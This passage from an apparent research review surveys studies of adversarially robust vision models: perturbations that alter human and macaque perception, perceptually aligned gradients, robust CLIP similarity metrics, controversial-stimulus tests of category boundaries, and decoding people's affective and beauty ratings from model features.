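### Changing what people see

If robust networks respond to the same features as people, a change that alters a robust network's answer should alter people's answers too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with versions of the ResNet-50 network that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. They used each version to compute changes to photographs of nine kinds of animal. Online participants then saw a changed photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine categories.

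The changes had an L2 length of up to 30, ten times the limit used to train the main robust network. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture, would move each value by about 8 per cent of its range. Random noise of that size doesn't affect people's answers, and changes computed on the ordinary network had almost no effect. With changes computed on the robust network, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original category.

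The researchers could also use the robust network to steer people towards a chosen category. People picked that category for the altered pictures 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Blending in a real photograph from the target category, within the same limit, had no measurable effect. Alterations made with the network also worked on arbitrary photographs from the internet (55 per cent) and on pure noise (70 per cent), although the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing.

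The match with people was still imperfect, because the changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second robust network. A network adversarially trained with a limit of 1 produced less effective changes than one trained with a limit of 3, and a limit of 10 also gave less disruption for a change of the same size.

These results suggest that even human-like vision could be exploited. If a directed change can make people see a bird in a photograph of a dog, a model with perfectly human-like vision would make the same mistake. The exploitable gap between the model and people would stay small, but an optimizer could still mislead both.

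Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, add that a network can find image changes that influence people even if its category boundaries only partly match theirs. Their experiments, which used pictures designed to make two robust networks give different classifications, suggest that the match is only partial.

### Controlling neurons

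The abstract *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes a similar test in five macaques. The monkeys viewed about 1,000 natural images while electrodes recorded neurons in three visual areas. For each of ten networks, including adversarially trained ones, the researchers fitted models overnight that predict each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the network's activations. The researchers then used each model to alter images so that a neuron should respond at a chosen level, and checked whether it did.

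How well a model predicted neural responses to natural images turned out to be a poor guide to how well it could control them. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust version predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, almost equally well but differed greatly in their ability to control them. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prince and colleagues, from the same project, as showing that adversarially trained networks give stronger control.

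*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict a neuron's responses well but control them badly. Fine, high-frequency detail varies little in natural images compared with other features, so a model can give it a badly wrong weight without making noticeably worse predictions. But to control a neuron, the researchers change the image in the direction of the weights, so a wrong weight has a large effect.

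A made-up example with two features shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a coarse feature has a standard deviation of 10 across natural images and a fine one has a standard deviation of 0.1. The neuron's response equals the coarse feature, but the fitted model gives the coarse feature a weight of 1 and the fine feature a weight of 5. If the features vary independently, the model's predictions on natural images have a correlation of 0.999 with the neuron's responses. But moving an image 10 units in the direction of the weights raises the model's prediction by about 51 and the neuron's actual response by only about 2, because nearly all of the movement is in the fine feature.

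This fits another of Wang and colleagues' findings. Models that failed to control neurons tended to add high-frequency patterns to images, which had little effect on the neurons. Yet some of these models could predict which images made with other models would work. A model's errors did little harm when it judged images from elsewhere, but much more when researchers used it to guide the search for images. The theory covers only simplified linear models, but people also fit reward scores to a network's features using ordinary examples, so the same thing could happen there.

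Similar weaknesses appear in models of human brain regions. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) shows that an imperceptible change to an image could greatly shift the response predicted from an ordinary network's features. In *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) synthesized sounds for which an ordinary and a robust network predicted different brain activity, then scanned people as they listened. The robust network's predictions were substantially better in every region of the auditory cortex they tested, an advantage that did not show up with natural sounds.

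### Why the gradients look meaningful

Tsipras and colleagues' explanation is that pictures contain both robust and fragile predictors of the label, and adversarial training leaves only the robust ones, which are also the ones people use. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) instead base their explanation on the directions in which a model is sensitive.

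Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural images form a thin surface within the space of all arrangements. From any natural image, some small changes stay on this surface, such as turning a dog's head slightly, while others leave it, such as adding static. Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if its output changes little when an image leaves the surface, compared with how much it changes overall. They prove that, for very small random changes, this is the same as having a gradient that lies mostly along the surface:

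share of squared output change caused by leaving the surface = ‖off-surface part of the gradient‖² / ‖gradient‖²

If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and 1 away from it, both sides equal 1/10. A gradient along the surface points from one natural-looking image towards another, so it would look meaningful to people.

It is harder to explain why robust training should produce such a model, since it penalizes sensitivity in every direction alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier must be sensitive along the surface, because that is where dogs differ from cats. Sensitivity away from the surface doesn't help it classify, so the penalty removes that first. They don't prove this for deep networks, but their experiments on small photographs fit it. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity away from the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same.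 With still stronger training, the networks also became less sensitive along the surface, and their accuracy dropped steeply.

The gradients looked most natural at an intermediate strength of training and less natural beyond it. Srinivas and colleagues measured this by comparing each gradient with the direction in which an image generator would change the picture to make it more typical. They used another neural network to make the comparison, so the peak is not a direct measurement of what people see. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments with people, an intermediate limit also worked best.

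This peak is consistent with both explanations. In the artificial task, an attacker with a limit above 1 could reverse the strong feature as well, so the robust-features explanation also implies that too much adversarial training does harm. The sensitivity explanation has the advantage of covering other methods, since Srinivas and colleagues found much the same pattern when they trained networks with random noise or with a direct penalty on gradient size. Both explanations could also be right, because the fragile predictors may be just those that take an image off the surface.

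### Meaningful gradients and robustness can come apart

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse effect, whether training a classifier to have perceptually aligned gradients makes it robust. They trained classifiers on unaltered pictures only, with an extra penalty whenever the gradient for a class pointed away from a direction that should make the picture look more like that class. The directions that worked best came from an image generator. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network had 0 per cent accuracy under attack. The network trained for aligned gradients reached 55.39 per cent against an L2 attack and 23.97 per cent against an L∞ attack, compared with 60.82 and 37.59 per cent for networks adversarially trained against these attacks.

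This suggests that the connection runs both ways, but cruder directions also worked surprisingly well. When Ganz and colleagues picked one arbitrary photograph for each class and trained the gradient to point towards it, the network still reached 46.63 per cent accuracy against the L2 attack. A direction towards an arbitrary photograph captures little of human perception, so much of the benefit may come from giving the network any consistent direction to follow. The quality of the directions mattered much more for a vision transformer, a different kind of network, which reached 15.47 per cent with one photograph per class and 61.02 per cent with directions from the generator.

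Meaningful gradients also don't require much robustness. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained networks with different limits on how much each pixel value could change. These are the networks' accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Limit in training | Unaltered pictures | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
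|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 |
| 2/255 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 |
| 8/255 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 |

Adversarial training with a perturbation limit of only 1/255 made the network's gradients follow the objects in the pictures. Aggarwal and colleagues judged this by eye, so the gradients may have differed in ways they missed. Training at this limit did not reduce accuracy, but the stronger attack still succeeded almost every time. Someone inspecting the gradients could therefore easily mistake this weakly trained network for a robust one.

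Weak adversarial training was also better than strong training for some practical tasks, such as locating objects. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks only on bird species labels, then used them to locate the birds in photographs. An ordinary network found the bird in 60.37 per cent of pictures, compared with 77.93 per cent for one adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 0.5 and 69.93 per cent for one trained with a limit of 2.

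### Similarity metrics from robust CLIP models

Most of this evidence concerns classifiers and pictures made by search. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial training also improves agreement with people's similarity judgments on unaltered pictures. They used CLIP, which, like SigLIP, learned to match images with captions.

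They made CLIP robust in two ways. One method, TeCoA, uses labels and trains the model to match an altered picture with the name of its class. The other, FARE, uses no labels. It trains the new model to give an altered picture nearly the same features that the original model gave the unaltered one:

loss = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖original features(x) − new features(x + δ)‖²

Neither method uses human similarity judgments. The test uses choices made by people who saw a reference picture and two others, then picked which of the two was more like the reference. In the NIGHTS data set, the pictures differ in things like pose, colour and the number of items. In BAPPS, they are small patches of photographs with various distortions. The attack changes each pixel value in the reference picture by up to 4/255. The table shows the percentage agreement with people for one CLIP network before and after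 the researchers also fine-tuned it on human choices from NIGHTS.

| Model | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary CLIP, fine-tuned | 95.4 | 0.0 | 71.2 | 0.0 |
| FARE, fine-tuned | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |
| TeCoA, fine-tuned | 95.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

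Adversarial training improved agreement with people on unaltered pictures in every CLIP network that Croce and colleagues tried, and also in DINO, which learned without captions. This is unusual because making a model robust normally lowers its accuracy, and these models did become worse at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses meaningless features, which gives the more meaningful ones more influence on the similarity score.

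After fine-tuning on human choices, ordinary CLIP caught up with the robust models on NIGHTS but remained about 3.5 points behind on BAPPS. It gained no robustness. A score fitted to human choices can therefore agree with people 95 per cent of the time on ordinary pictures and still be wrong on every attacked one. Under attack, the robust models kept most of their agreement with people on NIGHTS but fell well below chance (50 per cent) on BAPPS.

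Both data sets cover fairly narrow kinds of similarity, and better agreement on them didn't always mean better results on other judgments. Croce and colleagues also used the models to detect sexually explicit pictures by matching each picture to the most similar one in a labelled collection. Ordinary CLIP recognized 91.6 per cent of explicit pictures, but only 4.2 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The FARE model recognized 92.2 per cent, and 75.0 per cent under attack. Fine-tuning FARE on the human choices in NIGHTS raised its recognition of explicit pictures under attack to 78.8 per cent, but lowered it to 85.0 per cent on unaltered ones. Its recognition of harmless pictures also fell, from 88.6 to 78.4 per cent. Croce and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the similarity task.

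## Whether robust models and human-like models are the same models

In Croce and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made CLIP agree better with people about which pictures look alike, but fine-tuning ordinary CLIP on people's own choices did not make it robust. This suggests that robustness and human likeness are different properties, but the comparison covers only a few models and one kind of judgment. Other researchers have compared much larger collections of models, some to test whether human-like models resist attack and others to test whether robust models classify pictures as people do.

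### From human likeness to robustness

An argument about teaching gives one reason to expect human-like models to be robust. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) illustrate it in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* with a sixteenth-century alchemist who watches a modern chemist at work. Both know the same materials, but the alchemist groups them differently and so will probably learn the wrong things from the demonstration.

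They turn this into a game between a teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob, who each have a representation of the same familiar objects. Only Alice can see a new object, and she can describe it only by answering questions such as whether it is closer to the dog than to the canoe. Each answer rules out part of Bob's space as the new object's location. If his space matches Alice's, the number of answers he needs to locate the object grows at least in proportion to d × log n, where n is the number of familiar objects and d is the number of dimensions.

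If the two spaces differ, some of Alice's answers are false in Bob's space. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat this as a noisy channel, like a bad telephone line that flips each yes or no with probability ε. Information theory gives the most that one answer can convey over such a channel, its capacity in bits:

C = 1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

H(ε) measures how uncertain Bob is about whether a given answer has flipped. He needs about 1/C times as many answers as he would with a perfect match.

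| Comparisons flipped | Capacity (bits) | Answers needed, relative to a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The table is symmetrical because a student who knows that 90 per cent of the answers are flipped can flip them all back. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted a U-shape, in which models that agree with people very often or very rarely learn well from a few examples and models in between learn badly.

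They tested this on 491 image classifiers, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. They fitted simple classifiers to each model's features, using between 1 and 80 labelled examples of each class in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The five models most aligned with people learned best, and the five least aligned did better than five from the middle. A model's distance from the average alignment, in either direction, predicted about 20 per cent of the variance in learning from a single example per class.

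This U-shape differs somewhat from the one in the theory. The theory puts the bottom of the U at 50 per cent agreement, so a model below that point would disagree with people more often than it agreed with them. The experiment puts the bottom at the average of the 491 models. A model well below that average can still agree with people on most comparisons, in which case the theory predicts that it will learn worse than the average model. The good results at the low end may have another cause. For example, all the BEiT models had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, which could be due to their training.

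Sucholutsky and Griffiths also report that human-like models are more robust to "natural adversarial examples". They tested this on ImageNet-A, where the five most human-like models named 59.9 per cent of the pictures correctly, the middle five 10.3 per cent and the least human-like five 30.9 per cent. Those figures are for one of their three measures of alignment. With the other two, the most human-like models scored about 45 to 47 per cent. Human-like models kept some advantage after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

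ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that most ImageNet classifiers get wrong. Calling them "natural adversarial examples" is misleading in this context, because nobody searched for a change that would fool the particular model under test. Muttenthaler and colleagues also improved accuracy on ImageNet-A by fine-tuning models with AligNet, so human-like similarity probably helps with hard photographs, but this result doesn't show whether it helps against an attacker.

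The noisy-channel argument can't settle that either, because it assumes that flips occur at a fixed rate in randomly chosen comparisons. If one comparison in a thousand is flipped, the capacity is 0.99 bits and Bob learns almost as fast as he would with a perfect match. But an attacker doesn't choose comparisons at random. Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge that making an adversarial example means choosing an object on which the model and people disagree as much as possible, and they expect highly aligned models to offer fewer of these. That seems reasonable, but an attacker needs only one that is close enough to the original picture.

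### Human likeness under optimized attacks

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the connection with attacks of that kind. They compared 118 models' scores on Brain-Score's 106 benchmarks with their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Using several attacks matters because a model can seem robust only because its gradients give an attacker nothing useful to follow. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven models with a front end that imitates the brain's first visual area, because AutoAttack could not run on them. They suspect that earlier reports overestimated these models' robustness because of this problem with gradients.

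The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.25/255, 0.5/255 or 1/255. These limits are small for this field, but larger ones would have reduced the accuracy of most ordinary models to zero, leaving no differences to explain.

A model's average score on benchmarks based on brain recordings explained at most 13 per cent of the variance in accuracy under attack, a correlation of about 0.36. The average score on behavioural benchmarks explained 7.1 per cent under the weakest attack and had no significant relation to accuracy under the other two. The average score on what Brain-Score calls engineering benchmarks explained the most, up to 27 per cent, but many of these benchmarks measure how well a model copes with distorted or unfamiliar pictures rather than how human-like it is.

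Individual benchmarks varied much more. Many of the behavioural ones correlated negatively with robustness under the two stronger attacks, so models that behaved more like people on those tests were often easier to fool. The six benchmarks with the most positive correlations all involved texture. Some compare a model's activations with neural responses to natural textures. Others use pictures in which shape and texture suggest different objects, and measure how often the model classifies them by shape, as people usually do.

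With 118 models, about 5 in every 100 benchmarks unrelated to robustness would still correlate with it beyond ±0.18 by chance. It is unlikely that the top six benchmarks share a theme by chance, although several come from the same earlier studies, so they aren't independent findings. The mix of models is a bigger problem. Most are ordinary classifiers, but a few had undergone adversarial training. If adversarial training makes a model both robust and more reliant on shape, those few could account for much of the correlation. A preference for shape would then be a sign of adversarial training and would not itself make a model robust.

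Making models more human-like and then attacking them avoids this difficulty. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to name the object in a photograph and, at the same time, to predict the electrical activity recorded from a person's scalp while that person looked at it. The recordings came from ten people viewing THINGS photographs. The team trained 720 networks, one for each combination of 24 network designs, ten people and three random starting points.

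The networks became slightly more robust to optimized attacks, and those that predicted the brain recordings better gained more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. But networks trained on random numbers, or on shuffled recordings that no longer matched the right photographs, also gained some robustness, though less than the best network trained on real recordings. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a second task of almost any kind. Ganz and colleagues similarly found that training gradients to point towards arbitrary photographs helped. Only the rest of this small gain could be due to likeness to the human brain.

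### From robustness to likeness on ordinary pictures

Evidence in the other direction comes from models that already resist attack. In the earlier experiments with metamers and aligned gradients, adversarial training made models respond to features that people can recognize. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) tested whether adversarial training also brings a model's decisions closer to those that could be made from activity in a monkey's visual cortex. They used existing recordings from two macaques viewing 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories, such as cars, planes and faces.

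For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, the researchers found the direction in a model's activations that best separates the two, and did the same for the recorded neurons. They then measured how far each picture lies towards "plane" in each system, and correlated the model's measurements with the neurons' across the pictures in a category. The correlation is high if the cars that lie closest to "plane" in the model also lie closest to "plane" in the neurons. They corrected the results for noise in the recordings.

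| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey and the other | 0.57 |
| Ordinary models and monkeys | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained models and monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained models and one another | 0.69 |

The models that had undergone similar adversarial training became very alike, despite their different architectures, but they came no closer to the monkeys. This counts against the idea that adversarial training leaves a model with the features that primates use, since the models should then have converged on the monkeys as well as on one another. Two monkeys and about 100 neurons from each are weak evidence for a general conclusion, and Qian and colleagues warn against applying the result directly to people. The result also concerns only how systems rank pictures within a category. A model could rank cars quite differently from a monkey and still distinguish cars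 from planes as the monkey does.

### Pictures that make two models disagree

Ordinary pictures are a poor test of where a model draws that line, because accurate classifiers mostly agree with people about them, though they may do so for the wrong reasons. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that tells pets from wild animals by the type of camera used, since owners photograph their pets with phones while professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. Such a classifier could be very accurate on a normal test set.

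Their solution was to build pictures on which two models confidently disagree and then show these to people. Suppose model A should answer "cat" and model B "horse". For models that must divide their probability among the classes, a simple score for the picture x is

controversiality = min { probability of "cat" according to A, probability of "horse" according to B }

If A gives "cat" 95 per cent and B gives "horse" 80 per cent, the score is the smaller number, 0.80, so it is high only when both models are confident. A search program starts from random noise and changes the picture to raise the score.

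When two models classify a controversial picture differently, at least one of them must be wrong, and nobody has to decide in advance which. An ordinary adversarial attack relies on the original label still being correct, so its changes have to stay small. Controversial pictures can be arbitrarily strange, because people label them afterwards.

Golan and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Pictures designed to make two ordinary networks disagree usually looked like nothing in particular. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks predicted the judgments of 60 people better than ordinary networks did. They came second to a hybrid model trained both to classify pictures and to estimate how probable each picture is. None of the models predicted people's answers as well as other people's answers did.

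Reznik and colleagues point out a weakness in this method. Setting two robust networks against each other often produced pictures that people couldn't recognize. A classifier learns to tell cats from horses, not to tell either from meaningless patterns, so a strange answer to one of these pictures is little evidence of where its boundary between cats and horses lies.

### Robust classifiers against people

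Reznik and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger classifiers and with pictures that contain recognizable forms. They used four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L), which build up a picture from local patches, and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). Under AutoAttack at the same limit, their accuracy ranged from 42 to 62 per cent.

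The researchers searched only among pictures that BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, could produce, so that the results would look like objects. BigGAN turns 128 numbers and a mixture of class labels into a picture. For each search, the researchers picked two classifiers and two classes from a set of eight that included lions, golden retrievers, race cars and container ships. The goal was to find a picture that one classifier would label "lion", for example, and the other "race car".

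In each round, the search program generated pictures from 22 sets of BigGAN inputs, scored them with both classifiers, and moved the next sets towards the inputs that had come closest to the intended disagreement. It ran for up to 500 rounds. It didn't use the classifiers' gradients, so misleading gradients could not have distorted the results. The researchers kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination of the six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, 1,008 in total.

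Sixty people then each chose between the two class names for 168 pictures, so every picture received ten judgments. They also reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| ViT-B and people, on pictures made to target it | 48.6% |
| Swin-L and people, on pictures made to target it | 49.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L and people, on pictures made to target it | 50.8% |
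| ResNet-101 and people, on pictures made to target it | 51.3% |
| Majority vote of other participants and each participant, same pictures | 85.0–86.8% |
| The four classifiers and people, on pictures made to target others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers and people, average on all pictures | 67.3% |
| Two participants, average on all pictures | 81.3% |

Each classifier did no better than chance, which is 50 per cent agreement with people, on the pictures that targeted it. Ambiguous pictures can't explain this, because even when all ten participants gave the same answer, the classifiers matched it only 45.3 to 54.5 per cent of the time. The classifiers matched 48.0 to 52.6 per cent of the judgments that participants called certain, while the majority answer among the other participants matched at least 92.6 per cent of them.

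The classifiers did a little better when Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account. ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means complete agreement. Both scores were significantly above zero, but those of the two transformers were not.

### Why the design did not force the result

The experiment's design forces the average agreement across all four targeted classifiers to be about 50 per cent, whatever people answer. The two classifiers targeted by a picture always give opposite answers to it, so a participant must agree with exactly one of them. If participants agree with one classifier 60 per cent of the time, they agree with the other 40 per cent of the time.

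The design does not force each classifier to score 50 per cent. If one of them had drawn its boundaries where people do, the search could have produced a disagreement only by fooling the other one, and people would have sided with the human-like classifier nearly every time. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose answers followed one classifier's predictions, with as much variation as real people show. They repeated this for each of the four classifiers, and the one being followed scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent on the pictures that targeted it. In the real experiment, the most uneven split between two classifiers was 57.9 to 42.1 per cent, and no pair differed significantly from an even split.

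This rules out any of the four sharing people's boundaries, but it doesn't measure how much they differ from people overall. Four classifiers that were each right about most unusual pictures, but wrong about different ones, would also have divided people's votes evenly, because the search would have selected the pictures they got wrong.

The 17 further classifiers are more useful for estimating the distance, since the researchers didn't use them to make or select the pictures. On average they agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, which is a little over halfway from chance to the 81.3 per cent at which two people agree. The best reached only 73.2 per cent. They also agreed with one another only 67.2 per cent of the time, although the robust models in Qian and colleagues' study were strikingly alike on ordinary pictures. Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because the researchers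 searched for pictures that robust classifiers would disagree about.

The targeted classifiers also faced a test that no person has faced, because nobody searched for pictures that would make one participant disagree with another. Reznik and colleagues mention Kriegeskorte's earlier suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because experimenters can't show one person thousands of trial pictures. The 17 other classifiers weren't targeted, and they still agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

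Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones were not detectably closer to people. The researchers tested whether two measures of agreement with people correlated with model size, ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 models, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.48 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. All 17 were also fairly robust already, with accuracies under attack between 42 and 64 per cent, so the result is little help in comparing robust models with ordinary ones. It does suggest that choosing a higher-ranked robust model is not a dependable way to get closer to human judgment.

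### Robust near photographs, different further away

Reznik and colleagues attribute their findings to the adversarial training objective, which requires a model's output to stay the same within a small distance of each training photograph. Outside those regions, the objective doesn't specify where the boundary between two classes should be.

A made-up, one-dimensional example reproduces the main result. Suppose every picture has a position on a scale from 0 to 100, with all the training photographs of lions between 0 and 10 and all those of race cars between 90 and 100. One classifier has its boundary at 30 and another at 70. Both classify every training photograph correctly, even if an attacker moves it by less than 20.

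Now suppose that people's boundary is at 50. The two classifiers disagree about everything between 30 and 70. People agree with the second classifier from 30 to 50 and with the first from 50 to 70, so if pictures were spread evenly over the disputed range, each classifier would agree with people on half of them. Both classifiers are robust and give the same answers as people on ordinary photographs, but neither puts the boundary where people do.

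In this example, enough robustness would solve the problem, because a classifier that withstood every shift of up to 39 would have to put its boundary between 49 and 51. In practice, researchers use limits much too small for that. With a limit of 4/255 on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the alteration has an L2 length of at most 6.1. Gaziv and colleagues used lengths of up to 30 to change what people saw. Much of the region where human answers start to change is therefore outside the range this training covers.

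Raising the limit on image changes creates another problem, because adversarial training would keep the label "lion" even when the changes had made the lion look like something else to people. Golan and colleagues note that this can happen even within the usual kind of limit, since people have altered pictures by hand to change the true class while staying inside it. They regard a stable label within a set distance as a stand-in for human judgment, convenient because a computer can check it.

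Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much of the space of possible pictures a model confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise and changed it until the network was more than 90 per cent confident that it showed, for example, a cat. After repeating this many times, they calculated how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. With λ standing for the variance along each direction, their main measure was

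effective dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

This gives 10 if the pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if one direction accounts for nearly all the variation.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. The pictures that an ordinary network confidently assigned to a class had an effective dimension of about 3,060, so they varied in almost every possible way. Real photographs of a class had an effective dimension of about 10. Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robustness rose, to about 250 for the most robust ones. Greater robustness seems to remove many of the pictures that a network would call a cat but a person would not.

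This need not contradict Reznik and colleagues' finding, because Salvatore and colleagues included networks with no robustness, whereas Reznik and colleagues compared only robust ones. Feather and colleagues found a similar pattern with metamers.

Even the most robust networks in Salvatore and colleagues' study were far from human-like. For one that kept 71 per cent accuracy under attack, the researchers judged by eye that some of the pictures grown from noise were recognizable as a horse, a dog or a deer, the classes with the lowest dimensions. Pictures for most other classes still looked like noise, although the network was just as confident about them.

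However, the gap between 250 and 10 probably overstates the difference from people. The lower figure describes only photographs that somebody collected. A person would also confidently call some cartoons and sculptures cats, as well as whatever images a search against human vision might find. Gaziv and colleagues' altered photographs suggest that such a search would find quite a lot.

These experiments support a limited version of the first link in the argument. Adversarial training makes a model share some human sensitivities, mostly for images close to real photographs, and a directed change to a photograph will often affect the model and people in similar ways. But it doesn't give the model the same category boundaries as people. A search that isn't restricted to images close to photographs can find clear, object-like pictures that people classify confidently and the model gets wrong.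 An image generator trained to raise a preference score isn't restricted to such images either.

One possible remedy is to train models on what pictures look like as well as on their labels, to constrain them in the regions between photographs. The hybrid model's lead over adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 suggests this could work, but that lead came from ordinary pictures, and the difference on controversial pictures alone was not significant. Reznik and colleagues also cite work in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators relied on shape and made errors much as people do. It is not yet known whether such classifiers would also draw their boundaries where people do on pictures as varied as those in ImageNet.

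## Predicting what people feel and like from vision models' features

The comparisons so far tested whether models and people sort pictures into the same categories or judge the same pictures to be similar. A model could pass all of these tests even if its features contained no information about which pictures people find lovely or frightening. If human-like perception is to predict human-like representation of values, the features must contain at least this information. Researchers have looked for it by predicting people's ratings from the features of vision models that weren't trained on data about feelings.

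### Decoding ratings from activations

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, used features from 180 vision models to predict people's ratings of two sets of pictures. OASIS has 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. A group of 822 people had rated them for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a picture makes someone feel) and arousal (how strongly it stirs them), and another 751 people had rated their beauty. The Vessel set has 562 pictures of artworks, faces, landscapes and buildings, rated only for beauty.

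The method is linear decoding. The researchers ran each picture through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and predicted the picture's average rating as a weighted sum of them. They chose the weights w to make this total as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ Σ w²

The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a good fit would mean very little, because a layer can have far more activations than there are pictures, and enough free weights can reproduce any 900 ratings exactly, even random ones. The researchers also predicted each picture's rating using weights fitted only to the other pictures. They repeated this for every layer and scored each model by its best layer.

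People's average ratings contain some chance, since a different group of raters would give slightly different averages. To estimate how much, the researchers split the raters into random halves, correlated the halves' averages, and corrected for the smaller size of each half. The result is the split-half reliability, and their main measure is

explainable variance explained = (correlation of predicted and actual ratings)² / (split-half reliability)²

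For arousal, the average object-recognition model scored 0.688² / 0.963², or about 0.51. The table gives averages across all 72 of these models. Its third column gives the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's.

| Ratings | Model and group average | One person and the rest | Split-half reliability | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, OASIS | 0.688 | 0.481 | 0.963 | 0.511 |
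| Valence, OASIS | 0.663 | 0.643 | 0.992 | 0.450 |
| Beauty, OASIS | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.989 | 0.570 |
| Beauty, Vessel set | 0.671 | 0.461 | 0.862 | 0.607 |

The mean of the last column is 0.535. The best model trained on vision alone, a ConvNeXt network that learned from 14 million labelled pictures, reached 0.729, and the best CLIP model reached 0.870.

The formula slightly overstates the scores because it divides by the square of the reliability. In the standard theory of measurement error, a model that predicted the true average perfectly would have a squared correlation equal to the reliability itself. Dividing by the reliability would lower the Vessel score from 0.607 to about 0.52 and the others by at most 0.02. The average model would still explain about half of the explainable variance.

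On arousal, the average model's predictions were closer to the group average than 78 per cent of individual raters' scores were, and on the Vessel set they were closer than every rater's. But this comparison favours the models, because the researchers had fitted the decoder to the group average, while the raters were reporting only their own feelings.

### What makes the features predictive

Training mattered a great deal. On every kind of rating, each of the 72 networks did at least as well as an untrained copy of itself with random weights. But untrained networks can also predict ratings to some extent. In the *Less is more* experiment, predictions from untrained copies of VGG19 correlated with people's liking at 0.15 to 0.29, and the trained network beat all of them.

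The most predictive layers were usually near the end of the network, about 93 to 96 per cent of the way through for OASIS. The correlation with people's ratings rose by 0.424 on average from the first layer to the last. So the decoders depend mostly on features that combine information from a large part of the picture, and much less on local colour and contrast.

Conwell and colleagues also compared 24 networks that had the same design and were trained on the same indoor pictures, but for different tasks, such as detecting edges or estimating depth. The two networks trained to recognize objects and to recognize scenes predicted every kind of rating best. All 24 did worse than a network of the same design trained on ImageNet, probably because ImageNet's pictures are more varied.

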